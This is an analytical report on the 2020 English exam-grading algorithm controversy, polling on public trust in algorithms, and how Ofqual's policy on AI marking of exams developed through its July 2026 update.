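In Hansard's *Education*, Lord Houghton argued that the results showed the flaws of using either an algorithm or expert judgement alone. He called on the government to embrace "decision science", which involves finding the right balance between them, and declared an interest as an adviser to a company in that field. The 2020 model is an awkward example for his argument because it already combined teachers' rankings with statistics.

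Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute also discussed the exams on 14 October, in evidence for the Lords Liaison Committee's report (*Artificial Intelligence Committee*, 2020). She said the A-level results showed how many ways there are to define fairness. She wanted the public to be more involved in choosing between them, and outside scrutiny of technologies before organisations use them on the public. Taylor sat on the same panel as chair of the CDEI, six weeks after apologising to MPs as chair of Ofqual. He spoke at length about fragile public trust in the use of data but did not mention the exams, and nobody asked him about them.

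### Did the episode destroy public trust?

Kind and others said at the time that the exam grading had harmed trust in public bodies' use of algorithms. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society said, more cautiously, that the lack of transparency had "threatened to undermine public trust in statistics", according to Civil Service World's *Was 2020 a watershed for public sector use of algorithms?*.

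Deltapoll surveyed just over 2,000 UK adults for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's review of bias in late July 2020 and again in mid-October, which happened to be before and after the exam results. It first asked how aware people were that algorithms might use their personal data to support decisions about them. It then asked only those who reported some awareness whether they agreed that they would not mind a machine supporting a decision about them, as long as the decision was "fair and accurate".

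Both answers moved slightly in the direction that critics of the exams would expect. The last column below shows how large a change sampling alone could produce.

| Result | Base | July | October | Change | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of algorithmic decisions | All adults, about 2,000 per poll | 57% | 62% | +5 points | ±3.0 points |
| Disagreed with the "fair and accurate" statement | Aware adults, about 1,140 and 1,240 | 19% | 23% | +4 points | ±3.3 points |

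The margins come from the standard formula for comparing two separate samples, 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. The sample sizes in the second row are based on the assumption that the 57% and 62% were the people who went on to the second question.

The rise in awareness is well above its margin of error, but the rise in disagreement only just exceeds its own. The formula also assumes simple random samples, whereas pollsters usually weight their data to match the population, which adds uncertainty. If weighting increased the variance by half, the margin for disagreement would grow to 4 points, as large as the change. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a reported move from 19% to 23% could be a true change of little more than 3 points.

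The group answering the second question also changed between the polls. Some people may have first heard of such systems because of the exams, and they may have been more hostile than those who already knew of them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if opinion among those already aware had stayed the same, about seven in ten of the newcomers would have had to disagree to bring the total to 23%.

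The polls also cannot show that the exams caused the change. Other things happened between July and October, including the row over the housing formula, and there was no comparison group that had missed the news. The questions gave policing, credit scores, social care and recruitment as examples, but not exams. The second question also asked people to assume that the decision was fair and accurate, which the students disputed, so someone furious about the results could still have agreed with it. The polls covered only adults, so they left out many A-level students and the 16-year-olds waiting for GCSE results.

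In a YouGov poll of 2,076 adults for BCS, the professional body for computing, soon after results day, 53% said they trusted no organisation to use algorithms when making decisions about them. Only 7% trusted their use in education. Sampling error is small, at about 2 points for the first figure and 1 point for the second. But BCS had not asked the same questions in an earlier poll, so the results show that trust was low in August 2020 but not how far it had fallen; it may have been nearly as low in July.

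The two sets of results are compatible, because BCS asked whether people trusted real organisations, while the CDEI asked about a decision that was fair by definition. Many people could accept the principle and still doubt that anyone would apply it properly. In October, Kind told the Lords about a similar attitude among participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's public discussions, who repeatedly said that their trust in a technology depended on someone outside the organisation overseeing it.

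## Did it make Ofqual cautious about AI marking?

Ofqual, the independent regulator of school exams in England, does not let awarding organisations (exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. It already planned to keep human markers in charge before the grading crisis of August 2020, and it has mostly defended the ban on grounds other than the crisis, although the ban looks like a lesson from it.

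### The study that stopped

Ofqual started looking into AI marking seven months before results day. In a blog post of 9 January, *Exploring the potential use of AI in marking* (2020), it asked schools for about 3,000 mock answers to one GCSE English language essay question. Senior examiners would mark each essay several times to reduce error. Outside teams would then train AI systems on these marks and compete to predict the marks of unseen essays.

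Ofqual intended to use the results to model AI as a second marker, or as a monitor that spots inconsistent examiners and occasional mistakes. It wanted to improve marking by supporting human markers, "not by replacing human judgement". It called the project exciting, but expected any real use to take time and a lot of testing.

People were also wary of AI marking before the crisis. Tes' *1 in 4 people support use of AI in GCSE marking* (1 July 2020) reported a YouGov survey in which 26% of respondents were happy for AI to mark GCSEs and A levels. Universities, teachers and headteachers were more likely to object, although four in ten heads supported using AI to check the accuracy of marking.

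The business magazine Raconteur later reported that the grading crisis led Ofqual to pause the study, but gave no source. It quoted Robert Halfon, chair of the Education Committee, as saying that Ofqual needed "long reflection and internal examination rather than an AI revolution". Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who works on educational technology, told the magazine that the episode had "set the cause back".

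The pandemic could have paused the AI study even if the grading had gone well. By the end of June 2020, Ofqual had already reprioritised its work and moved many staff onto its pandemic response, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2019 to 2020* (2020). *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) adds that Ofqual paused work that would have burdened exam boards. The examples it gives are consultations on its regulations, guidance on accessible assessments and changes to enforcement, and do not include the AI study. But the study needed schools to set mock papers, and schools had closed to most pupils in March. Raconteur may still be right that the grading crisis made the study harder to restart.

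In the same 2021 report, Simon Lebus, then Ofqual's interim chief regulator, blamed what went wrong on concerns about the model and the appeals arrangements, along with "a general sense of lack of student agency". Ofqual accepted that its approach had damaged public trust in qualifications, and said the lessons had informed how it awarded grades in 2021. Those lessons were about grading students who could not sit exams, which is a different problem from marking exam scripts.

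### The 2023 letters

In 2021, Jo Saxton told MPs that teachers rather than algorithms should decide that summer's grades. Two years later, as Ofqual's chief regulator, she told the Festival of Education, a conference for teachers, that Ofqual would not allow anyone to rely solely on AI to mark students' work, as Booth reported in *Ofqual: We won't let robot markers take over*. She still saw a place for AI in checking human marking and spotting errors, the roles Ofqual had proposed in January 2020.

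Saxton based her objection on the technology, saying that AI was not "anywhere near as accurate as human marking", according to Tes. She had also asked a chatbot about uses of AI in assessment, and its list of risks seemed to her longer than its list of uses. The risks concerned fairness, accuracy, privacy and cost.

Some researchers at exam boards had reached a similar position in a different way. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Cesare Aloisi, head of research and development at the exam board AQA, wrote about the trust and accountability problems of AI marking. In *AI and exam marking*, Aloisi (2023) recalled arguing earlier that AI systems could not be good markers even when they were accurate.

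In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm that using AI as a sole marker did not comply with its regulations. In December, it told them more tentatively that using AI as the sole invigilator of a remote exam was "unlikely to be compliant", and promised to review this position as new evidence emerged. It thought human involvement was currently the best way to make sure that students' work was their own and to catch cheating.

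### The "precautionary principle"

Ofqual explained both decisions in an April 2024 policy paper, which the education and technology secretaries had requested. It banned using AI as the sole marker because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how a system reaches its marks could make AI marking unfair (Ofqual, 2024).

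The second reason was what Ofqual called a "precautionary principle". Ofqual would keep untested AI out of the most critical parts of the qualifications system while staying open to new uses that complied with its rules. Awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year, which people depend on to get jobs and places on courses. Ofqual therefore wanted evidence that a system was safe before anyone used it at that scale.

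The policy still allowed AI to complement human marking and check its quality, and awarding organisations could take new ideas to an advice service that Ofqual had set up in late 2023. Ofqual also planned more research on AI marking. It did not rule out AI as a sole marker, but said it would need further evidence first.

The 2024 paper does not mention the 2020 grades, the model or the protests. It lists public confidence among Ofqual's five objectives for AI, but Parliament made promoting public confidence one of Ofqual's statutory objectives in 2009, so its inclusion may not be a response to 2020.

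### Would the 2020 model count as AI?

In the same paper, Ofqual distinguished AI from the statistical modelling that awarding organisations use to support human decisions, and complained that people sometimes confuse the two. It took its definition of AI from the government's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, which describes AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". Ofqual took this to mean that an adaptive system can go beyond its original purpose and an autonomous one can make decisions without a human. Ofqual's example of a non-AI system is computer-based marking in which human experts set the rules and the software cannot depart from them.

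Ofqual did not say how it would classify the 2020 model, but these definitions imply that it was not AI. People fixed its formulas in advance, so it was not adaptive. Whether it was autonomous is less clear. Teachers supplied the rankings, but in large classes nobody decided each student's final grade, and the planned legal challenge was partly based on this point. The model is also hard to class as ordinary exam statistics, because it did much more than support a human decision.

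The 2024 policy therefore would not prevent Ofqual from using a similar model again, which suggests that Ofqual did not write it mainly to avoid a repeat of 2020.

### Students' legitimate expectations

Ofqual's published case for caution mentions the crisis, but the mention dates from 2026. On 13 January that year, Ofqual's leaders told MPs about new research on AI marking, at a hearing recorded in the Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). The research was a working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, in which Joanna Williamson, a research fellow at Ofqual, wrote that pandemic grading, including the use of algorithms, showed how changes to assessment can provoke strong reactions.

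The remark appears on pages 65–66, in a section on the possible consequences of using AI. It cites 2020 as evidence of how people react to changes in assessment, not of how well machines mark. It also came more than two years after the September 2023 letter, so it cannot show what Ofqual was thinking then.

The working paper's broader argument treats qualifications as a social contract. *Using AI in marking* (2026), an Ofqual blog post by Joanna Williamson and a colleague, explains the idea. Students spend years working towards a qualification, and they have legitimate expectations about how examiners will assess their work and how others will value the qualification. At present, they expect a trained person who understands the subject to mark their exams. A certificate is useful only while employers, universities and parents believe in it, so a change to marking could make it less valuable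 even if the marks were just as accurate.

Students also expect to be able to challenge a mark. When an AI system has produced the mark, the reasons for it may be unreliable, hard to interpret or missing, and the paper argues that the contract then breaks down. More accurate systems would answer Saxton's 2023 objection but not this one.

The argument is a better reason to delay AI marking than to ban it permanently. Students expect human marking because they have always had it, so their expectations could change if Ofqual told them about a new system before they started their courses. Students in 2020 had no such notice, because they were most of the way through their A levels when ministers cancelled the exams.

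Joanna Williamson thinks AI marking could be acceptable in principle with the right conditions and safeguards, but that the evidence does not support a general case for it in high-stakes exams. Evidence would have to come from the particular qualification, its students and its types of question. The blog post's summary more bluntly called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

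Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, made the same case in Tes, writing that Ofqual must give as much attention to AI's potential to erode trustworthiness as to its promise of efficiency. As Ofqual's chair in 2021, he wrote in its annual report that the approach taken in summer 2020 "did not command public confidence". That experience may have shaped his view of AI, but he has also predicted that AI "probably will be" used to support marking, according to FE Week's *Ofqual considering 'action' amid AI coursework concerns*.

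### The July 2026 update

Ofqual published a new version of its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026. In its notice, Ofqual said that "our regulatory approach remains the same", and it kept the five objectives. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reproduced the notice in its post *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The ban on using AI as the sole marker was therefore unchanged since January, when Ofqual (2026) stated in slides for a conference of exams officers that the ban included coursework.

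Ofqual's emphasis did change between 2024 and 2026. The introduction to its 2024 policy described the opportunities and risks that came with generative AI, including the risk to coursework. The 2026 introduction added efficiency, productivity and economic growth to the possible benefits. The business secretary had also joined the ministers requesting the paper, and Ofqual now promised to "enable safe AI driven innovation and growth" as well as to manage risks.

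Companies and professional bodies in the assessment industry welcomed the new tone and wanted to go faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in assessment, argued that human marking is an imperfect standard because examiners get tired, drift from the mark scheme and disagree with one another. Exam boards already use double marking and statistical checks for this reason. The association therefore thinks regulators should ask whether AI can make the whole process more accurate and fair, rather than require AI to be perfect.

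As evidence, it described a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system referred responses to a human when its confidence was low. The figure is promising but hard to interpret without knowing what counted as agreement. If an AI system agreed with the benchmark 91% of the time on each question in a 20-question exam, and the disagreements were independent, about 85% of students would have at least one mark that differed from the benchmark (1 − 0.91²⁰). Many of these differences would cancel out or leave the grade unchanged, and human examiners would also sometimes differ from the benchmark.

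RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* makes a similar case from the perspective of a company adding AI marking to its own platform. RM says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow, and that those requirements still appear to rule out AI-only invigilation. Both organisations have an interest in wider adoption, but they accept human oversight. They disagree with Ofqual mainly about how much evidence is enough and how quickly to act on it.

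In June 2026, a month before the update, Ofqual issued a fine over errors in the automated marking of IELTS, an English-language test that many people take to study or work abroad. The fine gave Ofqual a new reason to be careful, but it doesn't explain the 2023 letters or the 2024 policy, which came earlier.

### Other reasons for the ban

The most immediate reason for the ban was an existing definition, which the September 2023 letter applied to AI. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, told its centres that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking. Its *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* says Ofqual noticed, while exploring uses of AI, that a sole AI marker would fall outside this definition.

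The definition is probably older than the grading crisis. Joanna Williamson cites a 2017 version of Ofqual's conditions, which already required assessors to understand the criteria they apply. But Ofqual can change its rules. In June 2020 it introduced a special framework that let exam boards award grades without exams. The definition therefore explains why AI-only marking broke the rules in 2023, but not why Ofqual chose to keep that requirement.

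The limits of the technology are a better explanation for that choice than the 2020 crisis. Language models can give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and even experts struggle to explain how the models reach a mark. Studies have also found that the performance of AI marking varies between demographic groups. These problems would give a regulator good reason to worry even if the 2020 crisis had not happened. The timing also fits this explanation, because Ofqual acted in the year after ChatGPT's release, three years after the crisis.

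Government policy also encouraged caution. The White Paper asked regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. Ofqual's 2024 paper matches its own objectives to these principles. The principles cover most of the complaints students made in 2020, but regulators in other fields had to consider the same principles.

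Ofqual would therefore probably have banned marking by AI alone even without the crisis. The memory of 2020 may have made it less willing to relax the rule, though its published reasons do not establish this. Ofqual has not clearly over-reacted in the way the OSR feared public bodies would, since it still supports statistical modelling and several uses of AI.

### Which lessons carry over?

The 2020 model estimated what students would have achieved in exams they never sat, while an AI marker assesses work that a student has produced. The table below compares the model with two of the types of marking system that Joanna Williamson describes. The first, a feature-based engine, scores measurable features of an answer and learns from examples that people have marked. The second, a generative AI marker, uses a general-purpose language model.

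| | 2020 model | Feature-based engine | Generative AI marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for the result | School's past results, GCSE data and teachers' rankings | Student's answer | Student's answer |
| Can experts trace how it reached the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same input always give the same result? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Is there exam work for a person to re-mark? | No | Yes | Yes |

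The main complaint about the 2020 algorithm, that it judged students by their school's past results, does not necessarily apply to AI marking. An AI marker does not need to know which school a student attends, so a brilliant script from a historically weak school could get full marks. If a student disputes the result, a human examiner can also reread the script.

In other ways, generative AI is harder to defend than the 2020 model. People rejected the model even though its calculations were traceable and repeatable, so even a fully explainable and consistent AI marker would not automatically win public confidence.

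Averages can hide problems in AI marking, just as they limited Ofqual's equality analysis in 2020. An AI marker could match human marks on average while marking unusual essays too harshly and formulaic ones too generously. Joanna Williamson warns that agreement with human marks does not by itself show that a system is valid. Developers also need to show that it rewards the knowledge and skills the exam is meant to test.

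Another risk AI marking shares with the 2020 model is that one fault can affect a very large number of students. The 2020 model applied one set of choices to the whole country. Saxton said in 2023 that about 70,000 markers dealt with 15 million scripts, or roughly 210 each. An examiner who is too severe affects a few hundred scripts unless someone notices, but a single AI system with the same fault could affect every student who takes the exam.

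Human checks could reduce this risk, but they cost money. The AI system saves little work if examiners re-mark every script, but examiners who check only a sample may miss a fault that affects a small group of students. Joanna Williamson leaves open how much human involvement would be enough.
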